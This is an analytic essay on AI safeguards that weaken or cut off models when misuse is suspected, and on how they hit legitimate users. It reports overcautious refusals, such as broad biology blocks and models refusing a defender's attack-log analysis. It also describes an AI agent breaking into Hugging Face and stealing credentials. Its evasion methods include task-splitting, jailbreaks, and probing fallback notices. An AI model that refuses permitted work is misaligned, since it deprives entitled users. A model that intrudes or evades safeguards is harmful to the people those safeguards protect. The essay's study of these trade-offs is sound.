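# Could misuse-triggered capability degradation in AI models be turned against legitimate users?

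## What it means to disable an AI system when misuse is detected

Use-conditioned disabling is any mechanism that weakens, restricts or stops an AI system when its use meets a stated condition, usually a sign of misuse. A company that runs a chatbot may send a suspicious question to a less capable model, or close the user's account. Researchers have trained downloadable models to fail when someone retrains them for harm, and others have proposed chips that stop working once a licence lapses. These mechanisms are meant to stop people who want to do damage, but they can also affect legitimate users, meaning people whose use is lawful and within the terms under which they received the system.

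*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) defines misuse as using AI deliberately to cause harm. Accidents and incompetence therefore do not count, and the paper acknowledges that what counts as harmful is a political question. The definition also depends on intention, which no mechanism can observe. The available evidence is a request, a payment record or a change to a file, and much of the trouble for legitimate users arises because intention has to be inferred from it. In the paper's example, a question about the best ways to hack a network could come from a criminal or from the security staff who protect that network.

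### Some vocabulary

A current AI model is essentially a very large file of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which determine what the model produces. Inference means running the trained model to get an answer.

Most people use the strongest models as hosted services. The weights stay on computers that the developer controls, and users send requests through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets programs send requests to each other. The developer can therefore inspect each request, refuse it, or cut the user off. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run them on their own machines, where the developer can do none of these things.

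Fine-tuning trains an existing model on extra data to change its abilities or behavior. Developers use it to teach models to decline dangerous requests, and people who have the model's weights can use it to undo that training. Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse*, an overview for policymakers from the Centre for the Governance of AI, cites a study in which researchers reversed the safety training of several Llama models, Meta's open-weight family, for under $200. Filters around a downloaded model are weaker still, since a user can often disable them by changing a few lines of code.

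A classifier is a program that sorts things into categories. In this field it is usually a smaller AI model that labels requests or answers as acceptable or suspect. A false positive is a legitimate use that the classifier wrongly flags, and a false negative is a misuse it misses.

A cryptographic signature is a short code computed from a message with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. For instance, a chip could accept only licences that carry the manufacturer's signature. The check proves that the signer had the key, but not that they had a right to it or a good reason to use it.

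### From trigger to restored access

Every version of use-conditioned disabling has the same four steps. First, a trigger occurs, such as a classifier's flag, an expired licence or an official order. Second, a person or an automated system decides whether the trigger warrants action. Third, if it does, a response follows. Fourth, access may or may not be restored.

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) is the closest published match to this scheme. It adapts cybersecurity's incident-response routines to AI models behind an API. The possible responses range from blocking particular users, through limiting the number of requests, removing features and banning certain applications, to shutting the model down. A company can impose any of these manually or automatically. O'Brien and colleagues favour automatic triggers when failures unfold quickly or when a company wants to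 hold itself to a threshold it set in advance, and human ones when the monitoring has missed something or the decision needs thought.

O'Brien and colleagues illustrate the steps with an imagined case. A company raises the number of prompts that customers may send per hour, and a market for autonomous agents develops. Journalists then find that a political group is using such agents to destabilise a small country's government. The company's security manager takes the report to senior management, who restore the old cap for everyone except safety-critical customers already on a company list, such as emergency services. The cap stays for several months while the company identifies the culprits and adds tracking. Any ordinary business that had built a product on the higher limit loses that limit for those months, though nobody suspects it of wrongdoing. O'Brien and colleagues recognise this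 problem, and want developers to provide for such restrictions in contracts beforehand and to arrange substitutes for customers who depend on the model. They warn that a full shutdown could lead to deaths in some industries.

The main versions fit the scheme as follows.

- In a hosted-model fallback, a classifier flags a request, software passes it to a less capable model, and the user can later return to the stronger one, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains for the company's Claude Fable 5.
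- In an account suspension, repeated flags mark a user as high-risk, staff or software limit or ban the account, and the user has to persuade the company to reopen it.
- With tamper-resistant weights, harmful retraining is itself the trigger, the developer has fixed the response in advance, the model performs badly, and the way back is a fresh copy.
- With a chip licence, the licensor decides whether to renew, and a chip without a valid licence slows down or stops until a new one arrives.
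- Under a government order, an official decides that a model or a customer poses a danger, the supplier withdraws access, and access returns when the official or a court lifts the order.

These ways of disabling a system differ most in who makes the decision. A staff member reviewing a ban can ask the user what the requests were for. With tamper-resistant weights, nobody can do this, because the developer made the decision months earlier and has no connection to the copy on the user's machine. People want tamper-resistant weights partly because they work without that connection. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their framework because the restrictions are largely unenforceable there, so any protection an open-weight model has must be built into the weights.

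### The case for building such mechanisms

Proponents begin with what the models can do. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) recorded in the *International AI Safety Report* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all added stronger safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out help with biological weapons. By June 2026 Anthropic was more definite, judging in the system card for Claude Mythos 5 (the safety report that accompanied the model) that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Uplift here means help towards serious harm that those actors could not have got elsewhere.

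The argument continues that a written rule binds only those who intend to follow it. Even *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a critique of policies that try to contain offensive hacking by restricting particular models, grants that restriction "remains necessary for exactly the actors who will not comply". But it argues that restrictions delay attackers for less time than the policy debate assumes, because the general capability has already spread. In its experiments, the score was nine out of nine with an expert-built scaffold, the software that steers a model through a task, and zero in autonomous runs. A defender of restrictions can read the zero as proof that an ordinary attacker without a frontier model has no working capability. The paper responds that state-aligned groups and organised criminals already have the expertise, and that scaffolds become a commodity once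 someone publishes them. That response is persuasive about states but weaker about everyone else, and a restriction that stops only less skilled attackers may still be worth having.

Restricting a model on one subject may also make it possible to release it for other uses. Clifford points out that if models become dangerous enough, unreliable safeguards could become the reason not to release them at all. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defends the company's decision to block almost all biology questions at launch on the grounds that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model for everybody by weeks or months. This is the company's own account of what it would otherwise have done. The decision gave programmers a better model sooner, but it left biologists with a weaker one for the work they most wanted to do.

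*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes another way to divide access, in which the developer gives cyber defenders a narrow model that is useful for security work and little else. A criminal who obtained it could still use it for hacking, but would get no help with other harms, such as developing a pathogen.

### Weighing misuse against use

Nearly every attempt to stop bad uses also hinders good ones. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, and they make the most explicit attempt to say when a restriction is justified despite hindering legitimate use. They describe misuse as a chain in which someone acquires a capability, uses it, and causes harm, and society then responds. Other things being equal, they prefer to intervene late in the chain, when more facts are available. The police, for example, mostly punish crimes already committed rather than trying to remove the means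 of committing them.

In their view, restricting the capability itself makes sense when later measures are too weak, the harm is large, and the restriction can be precise. Toxic chemicals meet the first two conditions. Defence against a chemical attack is difficult, and punishment comes too late. A hosted drug-discovery model might meet the third by withholding highly toxic compounds, with an approval process for researchers who work on antidotes. Fraudulent emails tailored to one victim are harder to restrict precisely, because they can look just like honest marketing, and a filter on the text would obstruct many honest writers.

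Two ratios make the comparison more exact:

Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

Targetedness Ratio = (true-positive rate ÷ false-positive rate) × (average effect on misuses ÷ average effect on uses)

The product of the two is the harm that the restriction prevents divided by the legitimate value that it destroys. The higher the product, the stronger the case for intervening, and a restriction breaks even at 1. One passage in the paper defines targetedness as the reciprocal of the ratio used in the equation, but the equation's version is the one that fits the argument.

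A classifier that looks accurate can still block far more legitimate requests than misuses. Suppose a service receives a million requests, 1,000 of them misuses, and its classifier catches 95% of the misuses but wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate requests. It blocks 950 misuses and 9,990 legitimate requests, more than ten for each misuse. If a block removes the whole effect of a request, blocking does more good than harm only when the average misuse does more than about 10.5 times as much harm as the average legitimate request does good. Help with a biological weapon would easily meet that threshold, but help with a school essay probably would not. If flagged requests instead go to a weaker model that preserves 80% of the value for legitimate users and still gives misusers nothing harmful, the threshold drops to about 2.1 times.

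The most important input to the calculation is a guess, because nobody has a reliable count of would-be bioweapon makers. The totals also don't show who is affected, and the 9,990 blocked requests may come from the same few hundred virologists. Finally, the formula uses a fixed false-positive rate, but someone who wants to cut off a rival can try to raise the rate for that rival alone.

### How a legitimate user gets hit

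A legitimate user can lose access through error, spoofing, capture or overreach. Each has happened with older technologies, and each needs a different remedy. For example, a more accurate classifier reduces error but does not help when a password is stolen.

The simplest case is error, in which the mechanism misfires without anyone intending it. One weekend in August 2007, Microsoft's servers began to reject genuine copies of Windows as unlicensed. Microsoft's *Windows Genuine Advantage (WGA)* (2007) reported that this affected fewer than 12,000 systems between Friday afternoon and late Saturday morning. Their owners lost several features, including part of a security tool, until they validated their copies again. A follow-up post, Microsoft's *So what happened?*, traced the fault to unfinished code sent to the live servers by mistake. In a comment on the post, a software consultant in Germany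 described accusing a son and a daughter's friend of stealing the licence key. Errors can also be foreseeable. Anthropic drew its boundary wide knowing that this would block some harmless biology questions, which it counts as false positives.

The Windows episode also shows the limits of failing open, a common design choice. A fail-open system keeps working when it cannot complete a check, while a fail-closed system stops. MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, treats failing open as a flaw because an attacker who can break the check gets past it. Microsoft had nonetheless chosen it to protect customers, so that every copy of Windows would pass if the servers went down. But failing open protects users only when the servers don't respond, and in this case they were running and giving wrong answers. A fail-closed design would have left users exposed to outages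 as well.

In spoofing, someone supplies false evidence to make the mechanism act against the wrong person or fail to act when it should. MITRE gives an example from eBay, which displayed the name of the highest bidder in an auction and locked an account after three failed logins. In the last minutes, a rival could enter three wrong passwords under the leader's name, triggering the lock as designed, and then bid unopposed.

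Capture means that the wrong person gains control of the switch. A car dealership in Austin, Texas, had fitted the cars it sold with devices that could stop them from starting if buyers fell behind on payments. Carlton (2010) reported in *Texan accused of disabling 100 cars over Internet* that, according to police, a man the dealership had fired used a former colleague's password to disable more than 100 of the cars and set off their horns. Customers missed work and paid for tow trucks. The dealership at first thought the problem was mechanical, which shows that victims and operators may not recognise deliberate disabling.

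Overreach occurs when the rightful operator, rather than an intruder, uses its control improperly. In 2009 Amazon found that a publisher had sold Kindle editions of George Orwell's *1984* and *Animal Farm* without authorisation, and it deleted them from customers' devices. The violation that triggered the deletions was real, but the customers had done nothing wrong. According to *Amazon settles suit over deleted Orwell books* (2009), the deletions affected fewer than 2,000 Kindles, and the lawsuit that followed claimed that Amazon had never disclosed its power to delete books remotely. One plaintiff, a high-school student, found his notes for a summer assignment useless without the text they referred to. Amazon refunded the purchases, and its chief executive, Jeff Bezos, called its solution "stupid, thoughtless, and painfully out of line with our principles". Under the settlement, readers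 could get the books back with their notes, and Amazon promised not to remove e-books unilaterally again.

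## How hosted models detect suspected misuse and switch to a weaker response

Hosted models already routinely disable capabilities depending on how people use them. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, is a good example to examine closely because the company published a long account of its safeguards and of the attempts to break them.

### What happens to a request to Claude Fable 5

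Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gives only to vetted partners, but differs in having a group of classifiers around the model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), these react to requests about cybersecurity or about biology and chemistry, to distillation (collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a rival model), and to work on frontier AI development, such as designing AI chips or the systems that train large models.

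Detection of cyber misuse has two stages. As a model processes text, it computes intermediate numbers called activations. A small program called a probe screens all traffic by checking these activations for signs of an attack. If it detects something suspicious, it passes the conversation to a separate language model trained as a classifier. The decision to block depends on the results from both the probe and the classifier.

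A second stage can remove many of the first stage's mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that the probe wrongly flags 5% of legitimate conversations and the classifier wrongly confirms a tenth of those, so the system blocks only 0.5% of legitimate conversations. The second stage helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. This seems likely for a penetration tester, whom a company pays to break into its own systems, because the work resembles an attack even on close inspection.

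Anthropic trained the cyber classifier on examples of prohibited exchanges and on attacks that its automated testers invented. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model takes many steps with software tools, because these make large-scale abuse possible. The system may take a while to react to such a task. In ExploitBench, a test of attacks on the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns. A legitimate user could also be well into a job when the switch happens.

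What happens next depends on how the user reaches the model. In the web, desktop and phone apps, the request goes to the latest Claude Opus model (Opus 4.8 at launch), and a notice tells the user which model handled it. By default, the API blocks the request and returns a reason with a category instead of an answer. Developers can write their own fallback or turn on Anthropic's, which records the change of model in the response. Some other Claude interfaces always fall back, and customers cannot change this. Interventions by all four classifiers are now visible, although the safeguard for frontier-development requests initially gave users no notice.

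How much capability a user loses in a fallback depends heavily on the task. With its safeguards off, Mythos 5 reproduced 83.8% of known software vulnerabilities in the CyberGym test, compared with 78.1% for Opus 4.8. In another test, which required turning crashes in the Firefox browser into working exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. A programmer confirming a reported bug would therefore lose little by the switch, but a penetration tester who has to prove that a flaw is exploitable could lose nearly all of the model's help. Opus 4.8 also has its own cyber safeguards, so it may refuse the same request.

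### OpenAI's rerouting of Codex requests

OpenAI had introduced a similar arrangement four months earlier for Codex, its coding agent. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, 2026). *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), an independent guide for developers, describes the safeguards. The model refused plainly malicious requests, while classifiers monitored the rest and rerouted suspicious ones to GPT-5.2, an older model with weaker cyber abilities. If an account was flagged repeatedly, OpenAI could reroute all requests from it until the user joined the company's programme for verified users or the restriction lapsed.

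Within days, a bug led the system to flag some ordinary users for cyber abuse, though OpenAI appears to have fixed it soon afterwards. In *Ask HN* (2026), a thread on the forum Hacker News, a subscriber who had been using GPT-5.3-Codex since the morning of 12 February said it became slower in the afternoon and felt very different. The subscriber switched on logging and found that GPT-5.2 was answering. The subscriber calls this silent rerouting, whereas Vaughan, writing in April, describes an on-screen notice as well as the model's name in the logs.

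False flags continued after the bug. Vaughan cites complaints from developers whose code handled logins, read network protocols or tested security, all of which share vocabulary with attacks. One person was flagged while rearranging the user interface of their own program, without any security-related prompts. Vaughan's later article, *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* (2026), reports that a Codex update on 9 July began to treat routine uploads of code to private repositories as data theft. OpenAI withdrew the update within four days. Complaints like these show what kinds of mistakes occur but not how often, because users who had no problems had no reason to write in.

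If suspicious activity on OpenAI's API passes a threshold, the company may temporarily withdraw access, sometimes from a whole organisation, and requests return an error instead of a weaker model's answer. These rules, set out in OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, cover GPT-5.6 Cyber, which the company rates High, and GPT-6 Cyber, which it rates Critical. For customers whose data OpenAI does not retain, it can also block individual requests, and the error may arrive partway through an answer. Anyone who needs access back in less than seven days has to contact support. OpenAI expects the checks to affect only a small portion of traffic, but says they may sometimes flag legitimate defensive work.

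### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a small portion of flagged traffic can come mostly from legitimate users, as in the earlier example of a million requests. The reason is the base rate, which here means the share of all sessions that are malicious. Call this share *p*. Let *s* be the proportion of malicious sessions that the classifier catches, and *f* the false-positive rate, the proportion of legitimate sessions that it wrongly flags. Then:

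Share of flags that are correct = (*p* × *s*) ÷ (*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

In this invented example, one session in 10,000 is malicious, and the classifier catches 99% of malicious sessions but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. A million sessions would divide as follows.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Legitimate | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

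Only 99 of the 10,098 flags, or about 1%, are correct. Catching every malicious session would add only one correct flag. Lowering the false-positive rate would help far more, but it would have to fall to about 0.01% for half of the flags to be correct.

A flag in this example is still informative, because malicious sessions are about 98 times as common among flagged sessions as among all sessions. That is a good reason to look more closely, or perhaps to send one question to a weaker model, but a very poor reason to ban someone.

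Escalating only after repeated flags can single out the people whose honest work most resembles misuse, because a classifier that misreads a security engineer's work once will probably misread it again. If the table counted users and mistakes fell on them at random, requiring flags in two separate sessions would still leave about 98 malicious users and 100 legitimate ones flagged. The number of legitimate users would probably be higher in practice, since mistakes tend to recur for the same people.

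This arithmetic also helps in reading the main figure that Anthropic gave when it launched Fable 5, that the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. It is a trigger rate:

Trigger rate = (*p* × *s*) + (1 − *p*) × *f*

The trigger rate is the share of all sessions in which a safeguard fires, including sessions with real misuse. A false-positive rate would be the share of legitimate sessions in which one fires, but Anthropic's announcement does not separate triggers in legitimate sessions from those caused by misuse. If misuse of Fable 5 is as rare as in the invented example, the two rates are almost equal and nearly all the triggers affect legitimate users, but if misuse is common, many of the triggers are correct.

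The average trigger rate also doesn't show who is affected. Suppose 2% of sessions involve biology, and 90% of those trigger a fallback, compared with 1% of other sessions. The overall trigger rate is then about 2.8%, which is below 5%, even though biologists lose the stronger model in nine out of ten biology sessions.

Anthropic's over-refusal tests do not settle the matter either. Fable 5 refused just 0.01% of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects through the API, and 0.49% in the Claude app. But those tests measure refusals, and a fallback answer from Opus 4.8 presumably doesn't count as one, even if it is worse than the answer Fable 5 would have given.

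Anthropic deliberately made its biology rule broad, so a student who asks a harmless question about cell chemistry can trigger it. Anthropic would have to narrow the rule to prevent this, because a more accurate detector of biology would still flag the question.

### The cost to defenders and biologists

The best-documented harm to a defender occurred in July 2026 at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An autonomous AI agent broke into part of the company's systems, stole credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. Fortune (2026) later reported that OpenAI had acknowledged that a combination of its models, one of them unreleased, had driven the attack.

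Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) recounts that the company first tried to reconstruct the intrusion from a log of more than 17,000 events using leading AI models through commercial APIs. The requests included large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked them. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

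That first account did not name the models that refused. In a later report quoted by Fortune, Hugging Face identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and complained that they "refused a large part of that work". A fallback from Fable to Opus would therefore have done little to help this investigation. The usual defence of fallback, that a slightly weaker answer is much better than none, holds only if the weaker model answers.

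Better calibration would not have solved the problem, because the log contains the same text whether a defender or an attacker submits it. The provider needs to know who is asking and whether they have authority over the systems involved.

Hugging Face did not argue against safeguards on hosted models. It saw an advantage in using the substitute, because the attacker's data and the stolen credentials never left Hugging Face's own systems. It advised other defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack. A commenter under the disclosure noted that Hugging Face has processors to spare in an emergency and asked what a smaller victim should do. Another replied that GLM-5.2 runs on fairly modest equipment.

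David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, went further, arguing that restricting American models on tasks that Chinese models perform anyway only makes American companies less competitive (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He also cited a developer's claim that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models would not work on. That claim is one person's report, with no controlled comparison. Sacks's general argument has some force for work like reading attack logs, where a block inconveniences the defender and an attacker can also use GLM-5.2. It is much weaker for tasks that only the most capable models can do, which are the main reason for having the classifiers.

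There is good evidence that the switch happens often for biologists, but less evidence about how much it hinders their work. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the system card, describes the range of biology questions that send users to Opus 4.8 as "sometimes comically" broad. Anthropic's results suggest that the difference between the models matters in research. In blind comparisons, its scientists preferred Mythos 5's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus-class models about 80% of the time. These comparisons only measure how Anthropic's staff rated the ideas, and it is unknown how many outside projects the switch has slowed.

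People who receive a warning may also struggle to find out why. In *My Pro 5x Account Received a False "Cyber Abuse" Warning Email*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a paying Codex user complained that the warning did not identify the activity that triggered it. The user asked which request had caused the warning, which policy that request had broken, and whether a manual review could remove the warning. Without these details, an innocent user has nothing specific to contest, though a full answer might also show attackers what triggers a warning.

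### Why developers set cautious thresholds

A classifier typically produces a score, and the developer sets the threshold at which the classifier acts. A lower threshold flags more misuse but also more legitimate work. Anthropic chose a cautious setting for Fable 5 and conceded at launch that the safeguards were stricter than ideal.

The case for caution begins with how much harm misuse could do. If a flag removes a session's whole effect, then by Anderljung and Hazell's measure the classifier in the table breaks even when the average malicious session does 101 times as much harm as the average legitimate session does good. A serious cyberattack would exceed that ratio many times over, but the minor misuses that a broad filter also stops might not.

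Anthropic had long blocked only a narrow selection of questions related to biological weapons. One reason it gives for broadening its restrictions is a test on adeno-associated viruses, which carry gene therapies into cells. The company asked models to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus, but the test does not show that the models could design a pathogen, because it concerned one of the simplest viral traits to predict.

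A person seeking help with a cyberattack can also evade a filter that responds only to blatant requests by splitting the job into steps that look innocent separately. Anthropic tested this with an automated attacker that could break tasks into pieces and start again after a block. It got Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of a set of short cyber tasks and Opus 4.8 to complete 57%, each with its usual safeguards, but got Fable 5 to complete 5%. This shows that Fable 5's safeguards resist evasion, but some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses, so the safeguards also stop work an honest user might want done.

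Outside testers had mixed results. Anthropic and the security company Gray Swan offered rewards for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model past its safeguards. About 100,000 attempts in the public competition, over perhaps 1,000 hours, produced two jailbreaks for particular tasks and none that worked generally. But participants had no API access for automating attacks, could not rewind a conversation after a block, and were attacking Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards rather than Fable 5. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, got further. Within hours it had a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about hacking, and after about two more days it could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack. It had not yet obtained complete long attacks reliably.

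The results support Anthropic's more modest aim of making jailbreaks slow and expensive enough for the company to detect them before they are widely used. They provide much less evidence about legitimate users. One tester, ALICE, completed none of its assigned tasks but found that the safeguards blocked borderline requests inconsistently. That makes it hard for people doing honest security work to predict which parts of a job the safeguards will allow.

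The pressure to restrict these models has not eased since June. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, a successor to Mythos 5, did at least as well as Mythos 5 across its internal cyber tests and substantially better than Claude Opus 5 on almost all of them. As long as Opus models are the fallback, a defender who triggers the switch can still expect to lose a good deal of cyber capability.

### Trusted access

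A classifier cannot tell from the text who is asking, so both companies let some users establish who they are separately. In a trusted-access programme, the developer vets people or organisations and then gives them fewer restrictions. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic offered Mythos 5 without its cyber safeguards to partners in Project Glasswing, a scheme it runs with the US government for defenders of important software. It directed other security professionals to Opus 4.8 through a Cyber Verification Program. It also planned to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards for a small number of researchers while keeping the cyber safeguards.

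OpenAI began with more open access. Under the scheme in its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), individuals could verify their identity online, companies could apply for whole teams, and researchers who needed more permissive models could ask for an invitation. In April OpenAI added GPT-5.4-Cyber, which only vetted organisations and researchers could use. Vaughan explains that this model refuses less security work and can analyse compiled programs. OpenAI's *Frontier intelligence for cybersecurity* describes the current scheme, Daybreak, which is divided into Blue, for defensive work, and Red, for advanced authorised testing. Red needs a separate approval. An approval covers a particular person or service, project, model and product, so a tester approved for one project cannot assume that the approval carries over to the next.

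Verification requires users to give up some privacy. In *Cannot use GPT-5.3-Codex on Codex Cloud*, a forum thread, one user described having to provide government identification and a selfie video, and objected that paying $2,400 a year was apparently not enough. Anthropic also requires 30-day retention of all traffic on Mythos-class models, including from business customers, partly to find and reduce false positives. It promises not to train new models on this data and to log human access to it. A hospital or law firm may still be unable to accept these terms, and a company investigating a break-in may be reluctant to send stolen credentials to a supplier that keeps them for a month.

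Vetting also does not always work when it is needed. In the Hacker News thread about GPT-5.3-Codex, a later commenter, apparently the same subscriber, reports that the rerouting returned even after identity verification. A company under attack that has not already been vetted may have to wait for approval while the intruder is active. The developer who was only rearranging a user interface had no reason to apply, because nothing about the work suggested that it required vetting.

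## Degradation that the user is not told about

A user who sees a fallback notice can at least complain, retry or go elsewhere. Hidden degradation takes those options away because it lowers the quality of a model's answers without telling the user. Anthropic released Fable 5 with a safeguard of this kind on 9 June 2026 and dropped the safeguard within about 48 hours, after AI researchers and developers protested.

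### The safeguard in the first system card

Fable 5's safeguard for requests about frontier model development was hidden from users. In its launch announcement, Anthropic listed only the model's three other classifiers and promised to tell users whenever one of them caused a fallback. It described the frontier-development safeguard in the 319-page system card instead, writing that it "will not be visible to the user". *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the passage.

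Fable 5 would still answer the request itself, but Anthropic would make it less effective. The card named three possible methods:

- Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives, for example by adding an instruction that the user cannot see.
- A steering vector is a set of numbers that software adds to the model's activations as it runs, pushing its behaviour in a chosen direction.
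- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of weights, often new ones attached to the model, and leaves the rest alone.

Some press accounts described a different mechanism. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, wrote that Fable 5 would default to a less capable model, but the original card explicitly ruled that out. The difference matters to users because Opus 4.8 has published test results and anyone can try it, but nobody outside Anthropic could examine a weakened Fable 5. The distillation safeguard was also a separate measure, and it was visible.

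In the revised system card, Anthropic disclosed that early prototypes for weakening the model as it runs caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in deployed copies of Mythos 5. With the version Anthropic launched, the model showed no more apparent distress than the unmodified model did. Anthropic reported this as a concern about the model's welfare, but it also matters to users, because someone who ran into such a failure without being told that the model had been weakened would probably blame the model or their own prompt.

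Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If the estimate was right, the safeguard mistakenly weakened at most about 3 in 10,000 requests overall. But it could have weakened a large share of the requests from the few organisations affected. If all the affected traffic came from 0.1% of organisations, and these used Fable 5 as much as the average customer, the safeguard would weaken 30% of their requests. If they used it ten times as much, the share would be 3%.

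### Safety or competition

Anthropic said it worried that Fable 5 would speed up other developers, who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but a safeguard would also work against the customers most willing to break those terms. A spokesperson later also gave Quiroz-Gutierrez a national-security reason, saying that the United States and its allies lead in advanced chips and the software that runs them, and that Claude should not help adversaries catch up.

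Many critics thought Anthropic was protecting its business. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, argued in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that the measure had far more to do with Anthropic's competitive position than with safety. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). The frontier would therefore still advance, and the imbalance of power would grow.

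Howard's objection is strong if the aim was to slow AI development as a whole. It is weaker if the aim was only to avoid helping less careful developers, though outsiders then have to trust Anthropic's opinion of who is careful. Anthropic benefits commercially when a rival's engineer gets a worse answer, but not when a virologist does. This conflict of interest makes overreach more likely, and secrecy would have made the overreach harder to notice.

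### The reversal

On 10 June, an Anthropic spokesperson told Goldman, "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right." Early on 11 June, the company's developer account said that flagged requests would now get the same visible fallback as cyber and biology requests. frb1 copied the statement in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*.

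The restriction remained after the reversal, but it was no longer secret. In a second post, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals altogether. Lambert credited the company with acting quickly but said this did not fully repair the broken trust.

### The case for hiding a safeguard

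Anthropic defended its first choice by arguing that attackers can probe a visible safeguard. They can see from the notice whether a request triggered it, and reword the request until the notice stops appearing. The UK AI Security Institute has published an automated attack that improves its prompts using only this signal. To withstand such probing, a developer has to make the safeguard cover more requests, including harmless ones. A hidden safeguard reveals much less to attackers, so the developer can make it narrower. Anthropic said this had let it ship quickly with very few false positives.

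The argument is sound for an attacker who needs an immediate answer to each attempt, but less convincing for the intended target, well-funded AI laboratories. They can measure whether their training software runs faster after Fable 5 has worked on it, or give the model problems that their own engineers have already solved. They would still have some difficulty detecting degradation, because they have never seen unrestricted Fable 5 do the same work and so don't know how good its answers should be. Hiding the safeguard would probably have delayed these laboratories and cost them money, but not stopped them for long. They also knew to look for it, because Anthropic had announced it in the system card.

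It is also odd that Anthropic hid only this safeguard. If secrecy makes safeguards narrower and harder to evade, the case for it should be stronger for cyberattacks and biological weapons, where a single success could be catastrophic. Anthropic may have treated them differently because slightly worse help is enough to slow a rival, while a slightly worse exploit may still work. For the most dangerous requests, a developer would want to withhold help completely, and users tend to notice that.

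### What secrecy costs legitimate users

When Anthropic made the safeguard visible, it asked users to report false positives through a feedback command, a thumbs-down button on the fallback or an appeal form. None of these helps someone who doesn't know that the safeguard was triggered. Anthropic could have looked for errors in its own logs, but the text of a request often does not show whether it was legitimate.

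Hidden changes also spoil experiments. For example, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 scored 88% and Fable 5 scored 84.3% on Terminal-Bench, a test of coding tasks, and that a safeguard had passed the task to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of Fable 5's trials. Because the switches were visible, a reader can attribute the lower score at least partly to the safeguards. If the switches had been hidden, an outside tester would have concluded that Fable 5 was worse at coding. One developer replying to Anthropic's statement likewise noted that users could now filter evaluation results by the model that had answered.

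A third objection is that a company can widen a hidden safeguard without outsiders noticing. Users might feel that the model had got worse, but there would be many possible explanations. Goldman recalls that developers complained earlier in 2026 that unannounced changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had made it perform worse. There is no evidence that Anthropic secretly widened the frontier-development safeguard in the two days it existed. But if it had done so later, the public would have depended on Anthropic to disclose it.

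Perhaps the greatest harm is to people whose answers are never weakened. Lambert wrote that he could not trust the model for his own model-building work, although he had no way of knowing whether it would ever weaken an answer to him. A hypothetical example shows why this worry is reasonable. Suppose 5% of normal answers to machine-learning questions are poor, compared with half of weakened ones. If the safeguard weakens 0.03% of a customer's answers, the chance that it caused any particular poor answer is only about 0.3%. If it weakens 30% of them, the chance is about 81%. A research group cannot tell which rate applies to it, so it has to treat every poor answer with some suspicion.

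These drawbacks seem to outweigh the benefit of a narrower filter, at least for a safeguard meant only to slow rivals. A visible filter that fired ten times as often would still affect only 0.3% of traffic, and each affected user would know what had happened and could take the task elsewhere. The benefit could outweigh the drawbacks for a threat so serious that a few days of probing might lead to disaster.

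### More false positives in return for notice

Anthropic acknowledged that visible safeguards are easier to work around, so keeping them robust would mean more false positives until the classifiers improved. It did not say how many more. Some users disliked the new arrangement for other reasons. One complained of having to stop Opus, switch back to Fable 5 and try again after each fallback.

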